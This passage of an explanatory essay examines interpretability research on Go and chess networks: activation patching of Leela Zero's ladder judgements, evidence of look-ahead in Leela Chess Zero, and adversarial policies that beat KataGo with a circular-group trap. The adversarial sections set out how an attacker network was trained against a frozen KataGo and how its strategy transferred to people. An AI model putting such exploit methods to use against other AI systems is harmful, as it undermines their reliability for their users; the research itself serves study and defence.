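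The recovery score expresses the drop as a share of the full difference between the two boards:

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{clear}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{clear}}}$$

Here the three $\ell$ terms are the log probabilities of the ladder move on the clear board with the patch, on the clear board without it, and on the board with the breaker. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that reproduces the breaker's whole effect scores 100 per cent. If a patch lowered the average log probability from −0.925 to −2.15, the score would be −1.225 divided by −2.45, or 50 per cent.

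A score of 50 per cent corresponds to a log probability of −2.15, or a probability of 11.6 per cent, so the move has lost more than three quarters, rather than half, of the 36 percentage points between 39.7 and 3.4 per cent. The scores of separate patches do not have to add up to 100 per cent. Du found that some late layers have the opposite effect and make the network less confident in the ladder move when there is no breaker. One commenter pointed out that if some patches have negative effects, the positive ones must add up to more than the total.

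### One channel out of 256

Leela Zero's network has 40 layers, each with two rounds of convolution. Each layer produces 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per board point. That makes 10,240 channels to search.

Much of the network has little to do with ladder breakers. When Du patched each channel in every layer, 104 of the 256 had an effect below 1 per cent. A diagram of the other 152 would still be very large, and Du decided that mapping them all was neither practical nor likely to be informative.

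The first five layers were much simpler. Patching channel 118 alone in layers 0 to 4 produced 79.9 per cent of the breaker's effect. This replaces 1,805 numbers, about one in every 2,000 that those layers output. Patching the next most important channel, 244, produced 15.7 per cent.

Du then tried to find out how the network computes channel 118, by tracing which earlier activations feed into it. The search identified 154 pairs of a layer and a channel, spread over 89 different channels. Keeping only the routes through these pairs recovered 31.5 per cent of the breaker's effect, or about 40 per cent of what channel 118 achieves. The scores are easier to picture when converted back into probabilities, using the average for the clear boards:

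| Activations taken from the breaker board | Recovery score | Approximate probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0–4 | 15.7% | 27% |
| The 154 traced pairs | 31.5% | 18% |
| Channel 118, layers 0–4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Du found where the network stores most of the information about the breaker, but only part of how that information gets there. Du also describes patching in only one direction, from breaker boards to clear ones. This shows that channel 118's values are nearly enough to stop the network from playing the ladder, but not whether they are necessary. Patching from the clear board to the breaker board would help answer that.

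All of this applies to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. A convolution applies the same weights at every point of the board, so a rule for one place works elsewhere too, but it doesn't automatically work in other directions. Leela Zero had to learn each of the four directions separately, whereas a person learns one rule and rotates it. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on the ladder experiments with Du, found signs that each of the other three directions has its own early channel with a large effect.

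### Channels that look like something else

Du had hoped to find out whether the network searches internally, and a few channels seemed to do so. When plotted, their activations looked like a ladder in progress, as if the network were playing out the moves. But patching showed that these channels had no causal role in the network's choice. The plots alone would have led to a convincing but wrong explanation of how Leela Zero reads ladders, probably one that a professional Go player would have liked.

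Du gives no scores for these channels, and patching could miss a contribution if several channels carried the same information, since replacing one would leave the others in place. Even so, anyone who offers the picture as an explanation has to show that these channels affect the move. The same caution applies to another attention map in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, which highlights three black stones in a ladder and the distant black stone they could connect to by escaping. The paper concludes that the map captures the concept of a ladder, but it reports no test of whether changing those attention values changes the move.

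Channel 118 has a causal role, but calling it the "ladder channel" would be a mistake. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy network's output changed completely, while channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel therefore can't be the network's signal that a ladder is present.

Patching could not have revealed what the network uses to recognise a ladder, because both boards in every pair contained one. The mechanism was active on both boards, so swapping it made no difference and its recovery score was near zero. A recovery score measures only the effect of the difference that the researcher built into the pair. Finding the mechanism would require pairing a ladder with a similar shape that isn't one.

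A better guess is that channel 118 responds to something like a white stone further down the diagonal, and that other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters. Macelee's rule suggests two tests of this guess, neither of which Du reports. A researcher could move the breaker from between the two diagonal lines to a point that just touches them, and then one line further out. If the channel's activations follow the rule, they should change sharply only at the last step. Replacing the white stone with a black one should also remove the effect.

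### Heuristic or reading?

Du concludes that Leela Zero seems to judge ladders using simple heuristics, without internal search. The main argument is that the network seems to judge the ladder almost as soon as it can. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, so in Du's example the breaker could not affect the ladder move before about the fourth layer. By then the activations in channel 118 already differ drastically between the two boards.

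A ladder takes about 28 moves to reach a breaker seven diagonal steps away, and a handful of layers leaves little room to try those moves in sequence. The network wouldn't have to, because a ladder repeats the same pattern. A signal could move one diagonal step with each round of convolution, covering four moves of the ladder each time, and stop when it met a stone. It is hard to say whether this would count as reading the ladder quickly or as checking a diagonal for stones.

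Channel 118's behavior on the board without a ladder is stronger evidence for Du's view. If the channel held the result of playing out the ladder, it should change when there is no ladder to play out. The trouble with ladders of unfamiliar lengths also fits Du's view, because a method that followed the ladder's path should work about equally well at any length the network's layers can span.

Neither argument covers the whole network. About a fifth of the breaker's effect doesn't pass through channel 118 in the early layers, and 35 more layers follow. Du also fed the activations of intermediate layers directly into the final stage that produces the move probabilities. The eventual best moves already stood out by layer 10, but the output as a whole did not resemble the final one until after layer 30. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that Du measured only how far each layer's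 output diverged from the final one in this part of the work. That measurement doesn't show what the later layers do.

The claim that the judgement forms by layer 4 can't hold for every ladder. The star points in opposite corners are 12 lines apart, which is further than information can travel in five layers. If a ladder starts at one and a stone on the other breaks it, that stone can't affect what the network computes at the ladder move until a later layer. Du's boards also had only one plain breaker each. A shortcut and real reading would be more likely to give different answers on a board with several possible breakers, or one where White can choose between two escapes.

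The conclusion is therefore well supported for simple ladders of familiar length, but open for other ladders. It also doesn't generalise to other networks or games, since *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a chess network does represent future moves. The conclusion separates Leela Zero from people less clearly than it first appears to, because macelee's diagonal lines are a heuristic too. However, a person who doubts the shortcut can play the ladder out, as can the complete program using tree search, while the policy network alone has no known way to do so.

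Another kind of network may do better without search. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* trained two networks on human games, an ordinary convolutional network and one that also has Transformer blocks, which can connect any two points on the board directly. A probe then predicted from each network's activations whether the defender would escape. On 166,500 new ladders, it was right 59.15 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01 per cent for the one with Transformer blocks. The chance level is not 50 per cent, even though half of the ladders in the dataset succeed, because the scoring counts every uncertain answer as wrong.

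Distance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the convolutional network has ten layers like Leela Zero's, just enough for information to cross the whole board. The Transformer blocks may make the relevant facts easier to combine. The probe shows that the second network contains more information about how ladders end, but not whether it gets this information by anything like reading.

### A prediction about passing

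Du's ladder experiments rely on knowing what a breaker should do. Another experiment in the same study, on passing, needed no human account of the game. Players pass when no move is worth making.

The network has to give a probability to each of the 361 points and to passing, but its activations only have places for the points. The last stage first combines the 256 channels into two board-shaped sheets. Du looked at the weights of this stage and found that one sheet is shifted down by a row. This frees its top row, and the network calculates most of the score for passing from there. The other sheet contributes a little, with its third row from the bottom counting the most.

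That unevenness has no meaning in Go, where rotating the board changes nothing. But it implies that the network should be more likely to pass when its top moves are on the third row from the bottom. Du constructed an artificial position like this and ran the network on it in four orientations. The probabilities of the ordinary moves were essentially the same each time, but the probability of passing was two to three times as high in the orientation Du had predicted.

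No Go player could have come up with this explanation or would find it sensible, so judging it by whether experts agree would have counted against it. The evidence for it is that Du derived an unlikely prediction from the weights and the network then behaved as predicted. The three other orientations were also an unusually good control, because they kept everything about the game the same and changed only what should matter if the explanation is correct.

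The test is narrow, though. Du reports it for one constructed position and gives the change only as a ratio, so the pass may still have been very unlikely. The test also confirms only a minor side effect of the last stage. Du leaves open how the network computes that passing is a good idea and how that information reaches the top edge of the board.

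## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero and the solutions it discards

Leela Zero's ladder-like channels had no effect on its move, but there is better evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, the chess program that Lin and colleagues studied. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the program's policy network represents later moves in the line it is about to start, and that disturbing these representations changes the move it chooses.

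The study used the policy network of Leela Chess Zero ("Leela" from here on) without tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single run of the network. A slightly smaller version playing this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs' ratings.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Good players make many moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where simple habits would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and the best line of play for both sides. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the player's second turn.

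A puzzle stayed in the set if a much smaller network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so the replies are mostly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

These filters favour sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, up from 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures the piece there. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

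### Following information from h4 to g6

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and 24 attention heads in each layer carry information between squares. A move's final score depends only on the activations at the squares where it starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would also store information about a future move at the squares where that move starts and ends. If so, the activations at h4 in the example should contain information about the checkmate before Leela has chosen the knight move.

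They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move. They chose changes that barely affected the small network's output, because a difference that only Leela detects is more likely to involve look-ahead. They then patched activations from Leela's run on the copy into its run on the original, one square at a time, and measured how much the winning move's log odds fell.

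In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

The most important square is the changed square in the early layers, the third move's destination in the middle layers, and the first move's destination near the end. Something must therefore carry information from the third move's destination (h4) to the first move's (g6), and a single head in layer 12 seems to do much of this. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight from h4 to g6 (or the equivalent pair in other puzzles) to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together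 had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the ways particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after the third move. To test this, they blocked the heads for that type of piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines, while blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

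They also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from Leela's activations, given the first move's destination. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a randomly initialised network. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that Leela both represents the third move and uses it.

The evidence is weaker for puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. Most effects shrink, and in the layer 12 head the single weight matters less than the other 4,095 combined. That head may have a different function in these positions.

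### How close this comes to calculating variations

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes also predicted the seventh move's destination better from Leela than from a random network, but their accuracy was low. The layer 12 head that links the third move to the first also carries information from the fifth move.

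Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines, in which Leela gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. This is evidence that Leela compares alternative lines, something Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

A person calculating variations imagines a move, the opponent's reply and the next move, judges the result, then goes back and tries something else. Leela's computation is similar in some ways. It represents later moves, uses information about their consequences, and compares at least two lines.

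The main difference from a player's calculation is the role of the opponent's reply. A player can't calculate a line without considering the reply, but in both studies patching its square had little direct effect. Cruz could read the replies with probes, so Leela contains this information. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

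There is also no evidence that Leela goes through the moves in order. In the layers where patching has its largest effects, information passes from the third move back to the first. This is more like noticing that a rook on h4 would give checkmate and then looking for a way to make it possible. People do this too, but it takes less calculation than playing out a line. Cruz found that different heads matter in different types of puzzle, including one that matters more when the line ends in checkmate. He concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

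### Reading a move from a middle layer

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, because they needed to know which future moves to look for. Their results therefore couldn't show whether Leela sometimes looks ahead correctly and still plays the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined this question in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025, later revised).

They used the logit lens, which feeds a network's intermediate activations straight into its output stage. Du had used the same method on Leela Zero. A *logit*, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) explains, is the raw score a network gives each move before converting the scores to probabilities. The method works because each layer adds its results to a running total, which the output stage can read at any point.

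Leela also rescales the running total in every layer, so reading the total early would leave out the later layers' rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore zeroed what the later layers would add but kept their rescaling, then passed the result to Leela's ordinary policy output.

The resulting policies play recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, the policy read from layer 5 had a rating of 993, layer 10 had 1082, layer 13 had 1670 and the complete network had 2268. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

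One puzzle shows what the lens can reveal. Black can force checkmate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1. The table gives the probabilities for this move and three others:

| Black's move | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check (correct) | 53.3% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2, check | 30.5% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
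| Queen takes g3, check | 6.7% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Leela retreats the queen, although the correct move was far ahead two layers earlier.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not at the end. Leela must also give each of the player's later moves a probability of more than 50 per cent once the preceding moves have been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed similar filters and that Leela solved. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of them.

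### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test the simplest explanation, that look-ahead had failed. They found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination mattered most in the middle layers, and removing the single weight in the layer 12 head again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Probes identified the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

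In the puzzle above, removing that weight lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, a fall of 1.79 in log odds, but did not change which move Leela played. The same fall from 50 per cent would have left the move at 14 per cent and probably changed Leela's choice. Log odds alone can therefore show that look-ahead affects a move's score, but not that it determines the choice.

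Leela does look ahead in this puzzle, but that doesn't explain why it retreats the queen. Someone who knew only that Leela represents the winning line would predict the wrong move. An explanation of the retreat also has to identify what lowered the winning move's score and show that it was strong enough to outweigh the look-ahead. Finding a mechanism, even one with a causal effect, is only part of explaining what a network does.

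In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. This comparison requires running the network again on both resulting positions. In forgotten puzzles, the average winning chance is only 21.6 per cent at the puzzle position itself and rises to 75.6 per cent after the correct move. In solved puzzles, it is already 63.0 per cent at the puzzle position. The 97.0 per cent therefore means that the position is easier to judge one move later, not that Leela evaluates the original position as winning and then rejects the win.

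### Could the lens or the puzzles create the effect?

In normal play, Leela never chooses a move from layer 7, so the lens might give unfinished activations a meaning they don't have in the full computation. Some puzzles may also qualify as forgotten by luck, because the correct move can rank first in any of the 15 readings before the final one, counting the input. In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A crude preference for such moves would often pick the right one without any look-ahead.

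The example puzzle supports some of this suspicion. At layer 7, three queen captures with check share about 90 per cent of the probability, so a simple preference for queen checks would explain the reading well. It would explain the reading at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head, less well, because there the correct capture has 88.3 per cent and the other two have less than 6 per cent between them.

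To check the lens, Sandmann and colleagues restored certain constants that the later layers normally add and the lens omits. This changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and hardly changed the set of forgotten puzzles. Four other Leela networks also lost solutions that appeared in earlier layers. The researchers were looking for disagreements with the final output, so they chose not to train a separate decoder for each layer. Such decoders learn to reproduce that output and would tend to hide the disagreements.

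These checks make it unlikely that the effect depends on one setting of the lens, but they don't rule out luck. A more direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still first at layer 13. Removing the single weight in the layer 12 head knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9 per cent of them, and in 44.4 per cent when the researchers also cut the matching link in a layer 13 head. Removing the layer 12 head's other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8 per cent.

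So look-ahead was necessary for a good share of these provisional solutions, though the test leaves most of them unexplained. Sandmann and colleagues reasonably treat the figures as lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. But it is too strong to say that look-ahead produced all 8,648 solutions.

The choice of puzzles also guarantees that the last layers look harmful in this set, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the final answer is wrong. Over whole games the last layers help, and the rating rises by about 600 points between layer 13 and the end. Puzzles reward bold moves more often than ordinary positions do, so Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers apply a preference for safe play that is sensible in general but wrong in these positions.

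Leela's final choice of the safe move in the forgotten puzzles is a mistake even by the standard of its own training. The policy network learns from search, and when the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move.

### Steering away from safe play

To test whether a preference for safety causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues first measured what kinds of moves each layer favours. For a concept $c$, such as Stockfish's score for threats, they calculated

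$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability the lens reads for that move at layer $\ell$. The result is the average change in the concept if one picks moves according to that layer. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

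They then looked for a change in the activations that would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated its direction from ordinary chess games played by computers, without using any puzzles, and applied the change to every square at layer 13. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the strength of the change.

This is a large effect, but steering also helped where there was no earlier solution to recover. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones and solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. Overall, Leela gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. These figures imply that roughly 280 of the gains were forgotten puzzles and 240 were new. Nearly half of the gains therefore came from making Leela play more boldly on puzzles where that happened to work.

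Steering in random directions helped much less, so the improvement depends on the direction. Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether their safety concepts were stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that identified such moves better tended to help more when used for steering, but three of the four safety concepts helped more than this relationship predicted.

The best evidence that something overrides the solutions comes from steering the network at layer 2 towards positions where the opponent's king is vulnerable. This recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the correct move's probability through the middle layers stayed close to what it was without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. If steering had worked by producing a better solution, more of the gain should have appeared in earlier layers.

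Much of the override seems to happen in the final layer's feed-forward part, which processes each square separately after attention has finished. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before this step. Sandmann and colleagues have not worked out how the step lowers the move's score. They note that "safety" is their own label, based on Stockfish's concepts, and that Leela may represent whatever it is avoiding in other terms.

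## KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups

When a large group of stones closes into a ring, KataGo's network often rates it as safe although the opponent is about to capture it. Amateurs can see the danger, but KataGo can still make this mistake after ten million steps of search. In the forgotten puzzles, by contrast, tree search usually finds the right move even though Leela's policy network abandons it.

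The opponent sets the trap by building a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The opponent then encircles the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot be defended, but it plays elsewhere. According to the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program still estimates a high chance of winning many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

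### An opponent trained against one program

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues exposed the weakness in their paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in 2023. They trained an adversary, a network that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early version of KataGo without search. As it started winning, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to KataGo with more search.

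The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained another adversary, which found the ring strategy. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level, on the Go server KGS, and a novice among the researchers beat it. Yet it won most of its games against KataGo. A visit is one step of the tree search:

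| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. They tested it on ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

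Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice should win no games against either program. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, then learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. He also beat that bot after giving it nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jinseo took two handicap stones when he played KataGo.

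A person could learn the trick, which is important for explaining the error. The adversary had found a kind of position that people can describe in a sentence and recreate on a new board, not merely a sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network.

### Why ordinary games hid the difference

In ordinary games, KataGo's judgement of which groups will live closely matches the human concept of a living group. This agreement can't distinguish that concept from a procedure that fails only on large rings, because both would give the same judgements in those games. An observer who saw only those games could still reasonably conclude that the network had learned the human concept.

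Collecting more ordinary games would hardly have helped. KataGo's author, David Wu, thinks large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, a study of 50 games would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Zhou and colleagues took their 50 positions from KataGo's games against itself, so they would probably have missed the problem too.

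Wang and colleagues separated the two ideas with pairs of nearly identical boards. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring, but every group keeps its status and number of liberties, and the best next moves stay the same. The score changes by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo judge the two boards very differently, though a good player would judge them alike.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post that explains how to beat KataGo, suggests that the program misjudges groups that encircle live groups. Wu disagreed because he had edited many such positions so that the inner group stayed surrounded but the stones around it no longer formed a connected ring, and the misjudgement disappeared. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though it doesn't show what the network computes.

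### Counting around the ring

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, writing as lightvector, suggests that the network does something like walking along a group in every direction, adding up eyes or liberties until it reaches the ends. If the total is high enough, the network treats the group as strong. A large ring has no ends, so the network keeps going around it and adds the same eyes and liberties again.

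A convolutional network could do this by passing counts between neighbouring stones. One simple rule would be

$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties beside stone $i$, and $m_{i\to j}$ is the count that stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$. The sum covers the other stones of the group next to $i$. In a line of stones, the counting starts at the ends and reaches the right total, ignoring liberties that two stones share. In a ring with $L$ liberties, a count that has gone all the way round would have to satisfy $m = L + m$, which is impossible unless $L$ is zero. The count instead grows by $L$ on every lap. A ring with three liberties might look as if it had six, then nine, then twelve.

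A network with 40 layers of two convolutions each, like Leela Zero's, is deep enough for information to travel around a 20-stone ring four times. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, need not cause trouble, because a few layers can recognise the whole shape and such shapes appear constantly in training. Large rings are so rare that training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method.

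Wu calls this an oversimplification but has said he is over 70 per cent confident in the general idea. However, KataGo receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine as part of its input, so it may not need to count existing liberties. The double counting may apply mainly to eyes, or to some vaguer measure of a group's strength.

The part about convolutions can be tested directly on a transformer, which doesn't have to pass messages from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a transformer on its own self-play games until it reached professional strength. An adversary trained further against it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings, so the error doesn't require convolutions. A transformer could still learn a similar faulty count, because self-play gives it equally few rings to learn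 from.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutions and Transformer blocks. In 720 games that started with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.44 per cent of the time and the mixed one 23.91 per cent. Both networks had the same training, so the design seems to make some difference. But nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also did well against the original adversary, losing 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, before they trained a new adversary specifically to beat it.

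### What researchers have seen inside the network

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on the paired boards. In layer 26, breaking the ring changed two or three of the 256 channels across the whole board. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later version that had trained on rings. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual change.

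This is evidence that the channels respond to rings, but not that they cause the bad judgement. The researchers did not test whether replacing the activations changed KataGo's evaluation. They also acknowledge that the problem may start earlier, since the original and retrained networks begin to diverge strongly around layer 21. Leela Zero's ladder-like channels are a reason for caution.

The obvious next step would be activation patching, in which a researcher copies the suspicious channels' activations from the board with the broken ring to the board with the intact one. If KataGo then rated the intact ring as in danger, the channels would be part of the cause of the misjudgement. Even a successful patch would not show that anything had been counted twice, as Wu's account holds. To test that, a researcher could add a liberty to a ring and to a similar open chain, then check whether some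 internal measure of strength rises several times as much for the ring. No published study seems to have run either test, including in 2025 or 2026, so the double counting remains a conjecture.

### Training on rings

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games has started from positions with circular groups, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits.

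Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with later versions of KataGo. They also tried their own repair, which alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. The table gives the win rates of adversaries that had trained further against each network:

| Network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
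| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 59% | 42% |

By May 2024, KataGo's training had fixed the specific weakness found in December. The adversary that won 65 per cent of games against the December network won only 3 per cent against the May one. The higher figures for May come from a new adversary, which used a larger ring with a different group inside, so they don't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. The new adversary needed 293 GPU-days of further training, a small amount compared with KataGo's total.

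These variations barely matter to a person, because the shape of the inner group has little effect on the best play, and an amateur can defend against all of them by capturing that group. The repaired networks seem to have learned about particular kinds of rings without learning the general rule. Wu's less damning interpretation is that fights involving rings vary enormously and self-play covers too few of them. Even professionals find many ordinary races for liberties difficult.

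One adversary exploited an error unrelated to circular groups. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the superko rule forbids the usual recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the superko rule he selected. The network evidently did not account for the rule's effect there, although its input marks the moves that superko forbids. After KataGo trained on such positions, this adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

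The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, and the results do not show how vulnerable those are.

### Predicting where the network will fail

An explanation of a network should predict its mistakes as well as its good moves. The explanation that KataGo judges groups by their eyes and liberties, as players do, would be right about nearly every ordinary position, but it would wrongly predict that KataGo rescues a ring that is nearly out of liberties. Wu's account predicts this failure and that breaking the ring will remove it.

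Researchers could write down further predictions from his account before running the network. If KataGo counts a ring's strength more than once, it should overrate rings of either colour. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player noted that KataGo also neglected to kill a large circular group belonging to the adversary, which fits this prediction. Another argued that a network without the right concept should err in both directions, overrating some rings and underrating others. If KataGo often judged safe rings to be dead, double counting alone could not explain its errors.

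In the clearest positions, anyone can confirm the mistake by playing out the capture. Predicting the mistake is also a harder test of an explanation than predicting ordinary moves, because a vague statement that KataGo plays like a strong professional already predicts many ordinary moves.

An explanation can predict a network's failures without correctly identifying its computation. The convolutional networks and the transformer both misjudge circular groups, but they may do so in different ways. A researcher could also predict the failures from the training data alone, by guessing that a network will misjudge positions that are rare in that data. An explanation is better supported if it predicts which rare positions the network misjudges and which equally rare ones it judges correctly.

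### Do people make the same kind of mistake?

People also misjudge rare positions, but a professional who miscounts the liberties in a complicated fight still knows what a liberty is. KataGo might likewise have something close to the human concept of a living group but misapply it to circular groups. On Wu's account, the network adds up roughly the right things but counts some of them twice.

This is a fair objection to the claim that KataGo has no concept of life and death, but people can usually correct such mistakes easily. Someone who overlooks the danger to a ring can recount its liberties, and a teacher can explain the defence to a novice in a sentence. KataGo could search millions of positions and still miss the danger. Even after training on many rings, it failed on new variations.

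Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if it never reaches a point where a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally make a substantially better decision. They include "intentionally" because beginners often capture stones that are already dead. This usually wastes a move, but against the adversary it could save the circular group by accident.

An early version of KataGo seems to have benefited from the same kind of accident. As the adversary improved against later versions, it won less often against the early one. Wang and colleagues examined the games and concluded that the early version probably had not detected the traps. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

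## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying another network's games. In a more ambitious project, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. If the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards, they had presumably learned something from it.

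Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a similar standard in the 1980s. Its strictest form requires a learning program to teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who only studied the same examples. Such a test doesn't require players to agree with an explanation in advance. Zhou and colleagues could only ask professionals what KataGo's confusing stone patterns might mean, whereas a teaching test would show whether studying the patterns helped the professionals find better moves.

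### A direction that separates good lines from bad ones

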